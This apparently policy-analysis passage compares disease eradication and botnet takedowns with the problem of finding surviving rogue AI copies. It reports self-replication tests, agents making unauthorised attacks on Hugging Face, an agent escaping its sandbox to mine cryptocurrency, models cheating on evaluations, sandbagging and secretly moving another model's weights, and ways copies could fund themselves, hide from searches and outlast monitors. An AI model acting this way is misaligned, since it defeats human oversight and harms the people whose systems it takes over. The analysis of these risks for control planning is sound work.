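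DanaBot infected more than 300,000 computers and caused at least $50 million in damage. The U.S. Department of Justice's *16 Defendants Federally Charged in Connection with DanaBot Malware Scheme* (2025) names two defendants from Novosibirsk, Russia. Six months after the charges, a new version was attacking Windows users from rebuilt control servers, according to *Cyber Brief (November 2025)* (2025) from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the European Union's institutions. Members of the original group are most likely to have rebuilt it, but anyone else with the code could have done so.

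StealC gained some of Lumma's customers. In June 2026 authorities disabled 326 servers and 142 domains belonging to StealC and two other programs (Eurojust, *Operation Endgame continues*, 2026). By November somebody had rebuilt StealC's network, and police dismantled another 102 servers (Otto, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*, 2026). Police arrested nobody in the second operation (Martin, *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year*, 2026).

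The investigators had at least kept looking after June. Carsten Meywirth, who heads the cybercrime department of Germany's federal police, told reporters that "anyone who rebuilds their infrastructure after police action leaves new leads". Their continued search resembles Sri Lanka's quick return to spraying in the 1950s more than its slow response in the 1960s. It is too early to know whether StealC will return a second time.

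### How often do takedowns last?

These cases don't show what share of takedowns fail. Botnets that stay down usually don't make the news, so a list of well-known returns has the same problem as the list of 75 malaria resurgences.

The takedown of GameOver Zeus may have lasted in the sense that its operators never regained control, but it left many computers infected. The Register (2015) described GameOver Zeus as "scuttled", while Asghari and colleagues called the operation a tug of war between attackers and defenders. In six weeks of late 2014, the operation's sinkhole still recorded about 1.9 million addresses.

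A takedown can be worthwhile even if the network later returns. The operation against Emotet stopped nearly all its activity for ten months, and researchers thought the new network was initially small. The two operations against StealC and other programs also recovered millions of stolen passwords, which let the authorities warn victims. Trend Micro's figures suggest that the benefit was much smaller for Lumma.

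### Surviving software and surviving operators

Most of these networks returned because people rebuilt them. Deleting Emotet from a million computers did not stop its operators, who could write new versions, set up new servers and get help from another criminal group. Arrests might have stopped them, but many suspects were in Russia, out of reach of the police who wanted them.

Conficker persisted without such help, copying itself to unpatched computers after its creators had left. It could not reconnect to them or find a new flaw to exploit, so it slowly declined as people fixed or replaced their machines.

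An AI copy acting for itself would be more like Emotet's operators than like Conficker, provided it could do the work they did. It could look for new computers to run on and change its methods when one failed. Like Conficker, it could also exist in many places at once. Police can stop a criminal group by arresting the few people who know how to rebuild its network. If every surviving copy of an AI had that knowledge, capturing most of them would still leave a capable operator free.

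A surviving copy might instead be a set of weights in storage, which does nothing until someone runs it, much like the source code that Emotet's operators kept. The main danger would then come from whoever held the file, and investigators would be looking for a person as well as software. A running copy that could not act on its own would also depend on someone to use it.

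## How far are surviving AI copies like a remnant infection?

Nobody has yet recorded a population of AI copies that sustains itself outside its developers' control. In October 2026, Crawley and Tanaka modelled how one might grow in *Ecology of AI Agents*, and noted that nobody had observed such a takeoff. That is only weak evidence that no small group of copies exists, because a small group could go undetected, as malaria cases did in Sri Lanka's jungle in 1963.

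AI models have, however, completed the separate steps of copying themselves in tests, and agents have attacked real outside systems.

### What the tests have shown

RepliBench, a set of tests that British government researchers published in 2025, separately scores four parts of self-copying: obtaining resources such as money and computing power, obtaining the model's weights, installing them on other computers, and keeping access to those computers. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, success in the institute's self-copying tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing themselves on other computers and keeping access to them. The institute had seen no model try to copy itself unprompted.

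In May 2026, Palisade Research, a group in Berkeley, California, combined the steps in one test. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told models to break into a computer, copy a model and its supporting software onto it, and start the new copy.

| Model giving the commands | Weights it copied | Attempts that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
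| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 33% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | Its own | 19% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | Its own | 33% |

The Chinese company Alibaba makes Qwen, a family of models that anyone can download. Claude and GPT have no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen instead. The percentages leave out attempts in which the model refused. The larger Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 attempts.

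In another run, the smaller Qwen model spread from Canada to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each new copy carried out the next attack, and nobody stepped in after the first instruction. But the researchers had planted a simple security flaw in every target, left out the usual defences, and told the models which machine to attack.

Surviving AI copies may not need powerful servers. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report tests at the AI company Anthropic on cheap household devices. They split a small model across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. The model ran at 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, so a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes.

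In a simulated network of eight devices, a larger downloadable model, GLM-5.2, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but not the whole sequence. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists two important limits: the simulated devices required no login, and the model directing the copying ran on a separate server because it was too big to run on the devices. Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

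### Attacks on real systems

Some agents have gone beyond test targets. Crawley and Tanaka describe an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and the non-profit METR documented the incident in August 2026. The agents used a message board on OpenAI's internal systems to share security flaws and coordinate unauthorised attacks on other organisations' systems.

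Crawley and Tanaka also cite this as a case of agents recruiting AI systems that were already running. A population could grow that way without copying any weights, so searching only for stolen files would miss the growth.

### Where the idea of rogue replication came from

METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has studied the risk since 2023. That year, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues expected that further training could make existing agents much more competent, even if that training wasn't aimed at self-copying (*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, 2023). In November 2024, METR described "rogue replication", in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown, as a distinct threat. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the outcome as a self-sustaining population that outlives its original task and that no one has the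 authority to shut down everywhere.

Such agents would have to pay for computing power or steal it. In *AI Replication* (2024), the security researcher Chris Rohlf wrote that they could do freelance work online, collect rewards for reporting security flaws, extort money with ransomware, or break into underused computers. He noted that a single reward for reporting a flaw could reach tens of thousands of dollars. Air and colleagues estimate that renting a machine that can run the smaller Qwen model costs $1–2 an hour, or about $9,000–18,000 a year, so one large reward could keep a copy running for a year or more.

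There is already a minor example of an agent seeking income. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, researchers linked to Alibaba reported in December 2025 that an experimental agent had escaped its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission.

AI companies have given self-copying less weight in their safety policies as their models have got better at it. Air and colleagues write that Anthropic first treated the ability as a trigger for stronger safeguards, then in 2024 as a checkpoint, and by 2026 no longer listed it among the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer determines whether a model can be released. These changes don't show that the companies stopped testing for it, and Anthropic published its own tests in October.

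METR has also examined whether AI agents could start unauthorised deployments inside AI companies. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* quotes METR's finding that agents "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". An agent willing to cheat on a task might also take extra computing power to finish it, so copying could begin without any wish to survive.

### The sceptics' case

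Rohlf judged in 2024 that autonomous replication was extremely unlikely in the short to medium term. He pointed out that self-copying worms had once reached more than a tenth of the computers on the internet within hours, but had become much rarer by the 2010s. Software had become harder to exploit, owners patched it sooner, and defenders had learned to work together. He expected AI to help defenders much more than attackers.

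His argument also assumed that no existing model could find and exploit flaws in real time, and that has changed. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that models such as Anthropic's Mythos are finding thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws. The reasons he gave for the decline of worms still matter, because a flaw is of little use to an attacker once most owners have fixed it.

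Security specialists made similar objections to the 2026 tests. In *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Landymore quotes Jamieson O'Reilly comparing Palisade's targets to "soft jelly". O'Reilly added that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every new copy would attract attention. Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant, told Live Science that criminals using AI to speed up familiar attacks were a more realistic worry than a model roaming the internet. Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, wrote that Anthropic's experiment "was engineered to succeed", since the researchers used their own software to launch the models and tell them to spread.

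Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine wherever people develop AI. They also cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, while each copy in their tests took 30–60 minutes to make. The comparison is a little unfair, because the ten-day figure covers all kinds of intrusions, many of them less noticeable than a 119-gigabyte transfer. But even if detection took only one day, a copy would have time to make at least 24 more.

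Kurtzer is right that the models did no hacking in Anthropic's test, but in Palisade's they had to break in. O'Reilly's complaint about easy targets applies to Palisade's test. The Hugging Face incident partly addresses that complaint because it involved real systems, but it is not a known case of a model copying its own weights. The evidence for self-copying in the real world therefore still has to be pieced together from separate events.

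Watkins is probably right that criminals are the more immediate threat, but this doesn't make surviving copies less of a problem. If a criminal released a self-copying model, copies could remain after the criminal was arrested, much as Conficker kept spreading after its creators lost control of it.

### Where the comparison with disease works

Four features of the disease campaigns have rough counterparts:

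| Malaria and yaws | AI copies |
|---|---|
| R without control measures | New copies per copy when nobody is hunting them |
| Latent infections | Stored weights |
| Undetected pockets of infection | Copies on servers that nobody monitors |
| Resistance to insecticides and drugs | Copies that change their methods |

For AI, R would be the average number of new copies each copy sets up before it loses its computer. To push R above 1, a copy needs at least six attempts if 19% succeed, but only two if 81% succeed. Each copy takes 30–60 minutes to set up, so time would rarely be the constraint. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle is finding machines that are powerful enough, reachable and easy to break into. Insecure or rentable computers therefore play a role like that of mosquitoes in malaria.

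The comparison also holds because both kinds of campaign leave the conditions for spread in place. Investigators can close accounts and seize servers, but insecure and rentable computers will still exist. If the effort lapses, R can rise again, as it did when the insecticide wore off in Sri Lanka.

Unmonitored servers resemble the remote hamlets where malaria survived. The Decoder reports that Palisade's agent crossed borders as easily as it moved between machines in the same region. Investigators, however, would need help from the authorities in every country involved. A country that refused to help would be like the island of Tanna, where yaws survived because people turned the treatment teams away.

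The comparison is weaker for resistance. Mosquitoes became resistant to DDT through chance mutations and years of selection, while an AI copy could change its approach after one failure and pass on what it had learned. Nolan reports that small models in Anthropic's tests got better at one setup task when earlier copies left them notes, with success rates rising from 45% in the first generation to as high as 84% in later ones.

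Copies of one model also share its weaknesses, so a method that detects one may detect many. Air and colleagues found that their copies set themselves up in different ways, which would make detection harder. A copy would need to retrain itself to change its weights, and Rohlf doubted that legitimate online work could pay for training new models.

### Differences that make stopping early more dangerous

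A stored AI copy is more like a pathogen sample in a laboratory freezer than a latent infection, because it can survive without spreading. A disease dies out if R stays below 1 for long enough, as the last patients recover or die, and even latent yaws rarely becomes active again after ten years. A file can sit on a disk for as long as the disk works, and anyone can extend that time with almost no effort by copying it to a new disk. Three years without a case was evidence that malaria was gone, because most infections would have ended by then, but three years without any sign of a file is very little evidence that no copies remain.

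Publicly released weights are an even harder case. Nobody knows who has copies of Qwen or GLM-5.2, and their developers can't recall them. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine. Even if people shut down every uncontrolled copy of such a model, someone could start a new one the next day. Eradication is therefore impossible for these models, and control is the only option.

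Developers of secret models can at least try to find every copy, but doing so may become less useful over time. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that public models were four to eight months behind the best secret ones. If that gap held, public models would match a stolen model within a year, and finding its last copies would then do less to limit access to its abilities.

A capable copy might also notice the search and wait for it to end. Parasites can't react to a survey, so a fall in detected malaria cases was still evidence that malaria was declining, even when health workers missed many cases. A fall in detected AI copies could mean that most had gone or that the remaining ones were hiding. Those copies could also read any public announcement that the search was ending.

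The evidence on whether models would do this is mixed. The institute reports that models can sometimes tell a test from real use and can deliberately do badly when told to. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes an experiment, led by Dawn Song of Berkeley, in which a model moved another model's weights to a different server when it thought nobody was watching. Song said the prompt had not mentioned protecting the other model. But the article also describes Google DeepMind research suggesting that models' earlier attempts to avoid shutdown came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of reaching a goal. Models have some of the abilities that hiding requires, but it is unclear how often they would hide if their instructions did not encourage it.

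Copies could also multiply much faster than malaria. In Palisade's public simulator, which assumes unlimited easy targets, copies doubled about every 53 minutes and reached 13,000 in twelve hours. The researchers call this an upper limit, and Zhou and Freeman expect copies on household devices to take days to double. Even if copies doubled only every three days, they would increase a thousandfold in a month. At the pace of Sri Lanka's epidemic, which doubled every five months, the same increase took about four years, and officials in the 1960s still reacted late to their mistake.

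### Differences that make it less dangerous

A stored file can't restart itself, whereas latent yaws and dormant malaria parasites become active on their own. If no copies are running and nobody who has the file wants to use it, there is no outbreak.

A person with latent yaws shows no outward sign, but an AI copy watching for the end of a search has to keep running, which costs money and leaves traces. It needs suitable chips, electricity and a network connection, and somebody may notice the bill. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual chip use and network scanning among the signs that could reveal copies.

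Nolan reports that some of the largest models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At the same number of bytes per parameter as Palisade's 119-gigabyte Qwen model, their weights would fill nearly 5,000 gigabytes. Models this large have to run in data centres, where operators can monitor them and switch them off. Investigators could therefore concentrate on a limited number of buildings, a big advantage over spray teams, which had to visit every house. Watkins also thinks it isn't currently feasible for a model as powerful as Mythos to copy itself.

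This advantage is smaller for small models. According to Air and colleagues, Qwen's 27-billion-parameter model fits within the limits that the research group Epoch AI uses for a high-end home graphics card. Copies on household devices would be slower and less capable, but they could be in far more places.

A few surviving copies may also be too weak to recover. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, agents that work alone multiply only if each one's chance of success is high enough. But if agents succeed more often in larger groups, a population below a certain size can shrink, which ecologists call a strong Allee effect. In one example, the population holds steady when joint attempts succeed 20% of the time. A group of 16 succeeds only 10% of the time and shrinks, while a group of more than about 463 grows.

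Malaria had no such minimum in the branching model, where six cases were usually enough to restart an epidemic. If surviving AI copies depended on teamwork, six of them might die out. This would be a strong reason to worry less about small remnants, but it could easily fail to hold. Crawley and Tanaka's numbers are made up to show how the model works, and the minimum falls as the agents become more capable. Malaria also can't go from six cases to 500 overnight, whereas someone with a stored file and enough computers could start 500 AI copies at once.

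Defenders have an advantage too, because they can copy software as easily as attackers can. A company can write one fix for a security flaw and send it to computers around the world within hours, whereas yaws teams had to reach each village in person. But fixes work only where people install them, as the long survival of the Conficker worm showed.

Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws before copies exploit them. Rohlf expected this to favour defence, while The Decoder describes the future balance as an open question. Either way, a copy that stays hidden for several years will face newer software and stronger defensive models, while its weights stay the same unless somebody retrains them. Malaria parasites in Sri Lanka faced nearly the opposite, because people lost their immunity while the disease was rare.

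## What would follow if the search for AI copies were relaxed too soon?

### An exercise that ended with a surviving copy

The AI researcher David Krueger took part in a role-playing exercise in Washington in which the players shut down AI around the world but still judged that they had lost. His post *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?*, online by April 2026, describes the exercise and places it about a year earlier. The exercise followed *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI speeds up its own development and becomes superhuman by the end of 2027.

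In the game, an AI went openly out of control. The players, who included well-known AI specialists and senior government figures, agreed to unplug the servers internationally. That took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was "hiding out on a few computers here and there".

The game ended before the players acted out what happened next or had to decide when to stop searching. When they discussed the result, they largely agreed that the AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else and regain power. Because they only discussed this stage, the exercise is better evidence of how a remnant could form than of whether it would regrow.

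The game's rules determined much of the outcome. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes a session in which about a dozen people played roles such as the US president. Each half-hour round covered a few months, and the AI improved at the pace of the forecast. Adler played the AI, and a dice roll gave it values that put its own survival ahead of humanity's good. He admits that a real superintelligence would probably make better plans than his.

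Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 sessions of a similar game in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*. They warn that their conclusions are subjective, since the same three people helped to design the game, ran it and interpreted the results. Most players were also young, educated and well-off Europeans and North Americans.

A game can still show what informed people would want to do in a crisis and what they would lack. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* on four runs of an exercise at the research organisation RAND, in which AI agents spread through computer systems worldwide. In every run, the players wanted to shut down particular systems but doubted that the US government could do it. The scenario covered only about a week, though, so it too left out the period in which a search might lapse.

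Krueger has a stake in the question, because a story in which a late shutdown fails supports his case for an early one. He founded Evitable, a non-profit that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, and he calls for a global shutdown of advanced AI development in *Rogue AI is already here* (2026).

### An invented scenario

The following scenario is invented, and its numbers only illustrate how a search might fail.

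A company loses control of one of its models, and 4,000 copies are soon running on other people's computers. Governments order a large share of the world's data centres to shut down, and a task force hunts for the copies. It finds most of them in the first month, 40 in the sixth month, and none between the twelfth and the eighteenth. By then hospitals, banks and shops have spent a year and a half without AI services they relied on, and ministers are asking why the task force still needs its budget. They declare the emergency over, reopen the data centres, and leave the search to ordinary security teams, who investigate alerts but don't go looking for copies.

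If three copies survived and their number doubled every month once the restrictions were gone, there would be 96 after five months and 3,072 after ten. Security teams that noticed only one copy in 50 would report about two in the fifth month and 60 in the tenth. A minister who compared 60 with the original 4,000 would think the problem was still 98% solved, although the copies had regrown to three quarters of their original number.

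Most of these steps have a counterpart in the history of malaria or yaws:

| Step in the scenario | Closest event in the disease record |
|---|---|
| A shutdown stops most copies | Spraying cut malaria in Sri Lanka to 17 recorded cases |
| The task force finds fewer copies, then none | Health workers documented no yaws in the Solomon Islands from 1970 to 1981 |
| People demand their AI services back | No close counterpart |
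| Ministers cut the budget for searching | Sri Lanka's government gave surveillance less support as malaria declined |
| Ordinary security teams take over | Local clinics took over from the specialised yaws teams |
| Copies can read that the search has ended | No counterpart |
| Copies multiply while reports stay low | Malaria grew in Sri Lanka for four years without a return to general spraying |
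| Ministers no longer have a task force to send | Ghana had disbanded its yaws unit, and Sri Lanka many of its spray teams |

The most important difference is the demand to restore services. Spraying was a nuisance, but it didn't take away anything families needed, and Sri Lanka kept it up for five years. Few governments would keep data centres switched off for that long, so they would probably ease off sooner than the disease campaigns did.

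Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, expects the same temptation. He thinks a contained AI would probably stay out of sight, so people would be very tempted to restore whatever they had disabled. He writes that lifting the restrictions before removing the threat "essentially resets the clock to the pre-containment conditions".

### How the cost depends on what survived

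If the survivors are weak copies that need rented computers, ending the search early might do little harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that models could not reliably pass the identity checks that control access to cloud computing. Where those checks work, a copy that loses its computer can't easily rent another. R may then stay below 1, and the last copies would disappear even if nobody found them. Dropping the checks along with the search would do more harm.

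That finding may already be out of date, because models have improved quickly since February. Identity checks also don't protect computers that a copy breaks into. But weak copies would leave traces as they multiplied again, so stopping too early would probably lead to a second clean-up, like the one police carried out against the StealC password thieves.

A dormant file is different because a longer search may not find it. Suppose officials think there is a 50% chance that someone still has the file, and that anyone who has it would have a 5% chance of running it each year. Three years with no sign of it running should lower their 50% estimate only to 46%, and ten years to 37%. They would therefore lose little by ending an intensive search after one year instead of three.

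They would lose much more by dismantling the team that could respond when somebody ran the file and perhaps started many copies at once. The harm would be smaller if defences had improved or public models had caught up by then.

Early relaxation could be far worse if the surviving AI could plan around the search and wait for it to end. Gruetzemacher suggests that such an AI wouldn't have to keep running, since a much simpler program could restart it once the restrictions eased. The AI could also use what it learned from its first attempt. The world might then have no second chance, as Krueger's fellow players believed.

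Waiting longer would not reliably solve this problem either, because an AI could wait out any search whose end it could predict. Officials would need evidence that didn't depend on the AI's behavior. Gruetzemacher writes that replacing the affected network and computing equipment could give nearly complete confidence, though he doubts that anyone would pay for it unless the damage had come close to threatening human survival.

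All three kinds of survivor could produce the same lack of detections. But officials would have one advantage over the malaria campaigns, because the developer would still have the original model and could test whether it can pass identity checks, break into computers or carry out plans that take months. If the model did poorly, that would be only partly reassuring, since models can deliberately do badly on tests and a copy might have improved since it escaped.

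### The case against an endless emergency

Gruetzemacher says the only certain way to neutralise a rogue AI is to leave the restrictions in place indefinitely. The drawback is the harm the restrictions would do. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three extreme measures for RAND and found that none was likely to be reliable.

The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, so that electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. Covering the contiguous United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Ordinary buildings would shield many of the computers inside, but the pulses could badly damage the power grid that people depend on. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for the start of an attack and retaliate.

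A second option is to shut down the internet. Twelve organisations, nine of them based in the United States, run the root servers, which help computers turn website names into numerical addresses. But many networks keep their own copies of the records, so if the root servers were shut down, most lookups would fail only after about a day. A capable AI could also use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting the physical connections would be harder still, because there are more than 600 active or planned submarine cables, as well as satellites and private links.

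Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and delete the copies, and organise that work without the internet. Meanwhile the shutdown would disrupt banking, public safety and control systems for essential services.

Vermeer thinks specialised AI tools are more likely to work than other options, but they are still speculative. One kind would spread through computers and use up the processing power that a rogue AI needs. Another would find and delete the rogue AI, but a tool with enough freedom to succeed at this might itself escape human control.

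Vermeer considered only measures with global reach that the United States might take alone at short notice, so these findings don't count against local ones such as cutting the power to a data centre. But Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that US officials could not do even that quickly within the law. Backup generators or batteries could also keep a data centre running, as on-site power did in two recent events when centres lost their grid connection.

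Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous AI on hardware that officials can identify. Those conditions fit the start of an emergency better than its end, when a few copies remain in unknown places. The longer a general shutdown lasts, the more of the disruption falls on computers that have no copy. McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that even a planned stop could disrupt daily work around the world.

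A general shutdown also removes AI that defenders could use. Krueger writes that he and the other players had switched off every AI that might have competed with the rogue one. In all four of RAND's runs, some players argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would require AI, and they wanted plans to keep developing it during a crisis.

Governments could exempt defensive systems from a shutdown, but they would then have to trust those systems during an emergency caused by AI. Krueger asks whether fighting a rogue AI this way would mean handing ever more power to other AIs. The exemption makes more sense for narrow jobs, such as finding security flaws, than for running the whole response.

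### What companies plan to do

Companies' current plans mostly concern how to stop an AI. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, then expanded it after its agents attacked Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The agents had used their message board for months without staff knowing.

Under the new procedure described in Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, an AI monitor reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI wants shutdowns for severe problems to become fully automatic. It calculates that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

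Anthropic has concentrated on testing whether AI monitors detect sabotage. It tested its monitors on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitors caught eight of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a different kind of switch, which blocks the passwords and other credentials an agent needs for its work.

All of these measures end when the agent stops. They don't cover who would look for copies elsewhere, how long the search would last, or what evidence would justify restarting the model. Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues (2026) point to the emergency systems that halt refineries and chemical plants in *AI Kill Switches*. The comparison works for the shutdown itself, but refineries don't have copies that could still be running in another country.

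A company could therefore stop every agent it knew about and still have others running. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls these a "shadow population". Nobody at the company would be supervising them, but people could still trace their actions to it. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and others are preparing for a runaway AI and rehearsing scenarios. Those plans may deal with the aftermath more fully.

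Government planning has the same gap. Colgan and colleagues find that American proposals focus on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how to carry out the decision. China's emergency law does have four phases ending in recovery and reconstruction, and a Chinese standards committee has adopted them for AI. But *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that much of the technical work remains to be done.

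### Three ways to ease off

Governments could lift the emergency restrictions but keep searching indefinitely. This would cost much less than a permanent shutdown and preserve the chance of finding the last copy. That chance matters a great deal if Krueger is right that people can stop a rogue AI only by tracking down or containing every copy. India's example is somewhat encouraging, since it kept looking for yaws for more than a decade after its last case, using health workers it already employed.

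India's health workers could see whether a child had sores, but a permanent search for stored weights would require access to private computers and disks, with no end date. Players in two of the RAND exercises raised concerns about security and civil rights when they discussed building shutdown switches into networked products. Searching everyone's files would be much more intrusive and could still miss a disk in a drawer. A permanent search is easier to defend if it is limited to running copies and to people investigators already suspect.

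Easing off in stages would let officials test directly what happens without the restrictions, which searching alone cannot show. They could reopen the data centres in one region, keep searching there at full strength, and wait before reopening the next. Gruetzemacher recommends restarting systems in a limited "safe mode" until checks show that the threat has gone. Officials would also agree in advance which findings would bring the restrictions back. They could start from the warning signs in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026).

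This policy depends on a fast response. Suppose investigators find ten copies, and their number doubles every three days. There will be 20 copies if the restrictions return within three days, but about 10,000 if ministers take a month to decide. The restrictions should therefore return by default unless someone quickly shows that the alarm was false. OpenAI's staff follow a similar rule, and must pause an agent unless they can show within 30 minutes that an alarm was false. Frequent false alarms would soon make such a rule unpopular, so a single confirmed copy might trigger only a local shutdown, with a general one reserved for signs of wider spread.

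Leaders are also more likely to bring restrictions back if the restrictions do less harm. Gruetzemacher argues for preparing food supplies, medicine and backup power so that leaders are less afraid to act. But people could come to treat any set of triggers as a pass mark, as they did with WHO's malaria thresholds. An AI that knew the triggers could also stay below them until the last stage was over, so a staged return is a much better test for weak copies than for one that plans ahead.

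Hardening would make computers, and the supply of computing power, so hard to exploit that a remnant could not grow. It has the advantage of working against copies that nobody has found. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* adds that defences able to stop a superintelligence would also protect against hostile states, criminals and companies trying to seize power. They would also make publicly released models less dangerous, which searching for copies cannot do.

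Some proposed measures control the hardware. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would stop working without a valid licence. Gruetzemacher suggests robots that people must regularly re-authorise, with a hardware check that software cannot override. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends protecting model weights better, which would make it harder for new remnants to form.

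Hardening would take years and have to cover most of the world. According to Axios, the think tank accepts that today's licensing technology needs better protection against tampering and that countries would have to coordinate. Licences on new chips would not affect the chips already in use, and small models can run on household devices. Whoever issued the licences would also gain the power to switch off other people's computers.

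Nobody could be sure in advance that hardening had brought R below 1. A staged reopening could test this, so there is good reason to combine the two policies. Governments could start hardening during the shutdown, reopen one region at a time to see whether copies multiply, and keep a small permanent team to deal with any stored file that someone later runs. This should work reasonably well against weak copies and dormant files. Nobody has a dependable answer to an AI that can plan around these measures, and Vermeer concludes that the priority must be to prevent such a crisis.
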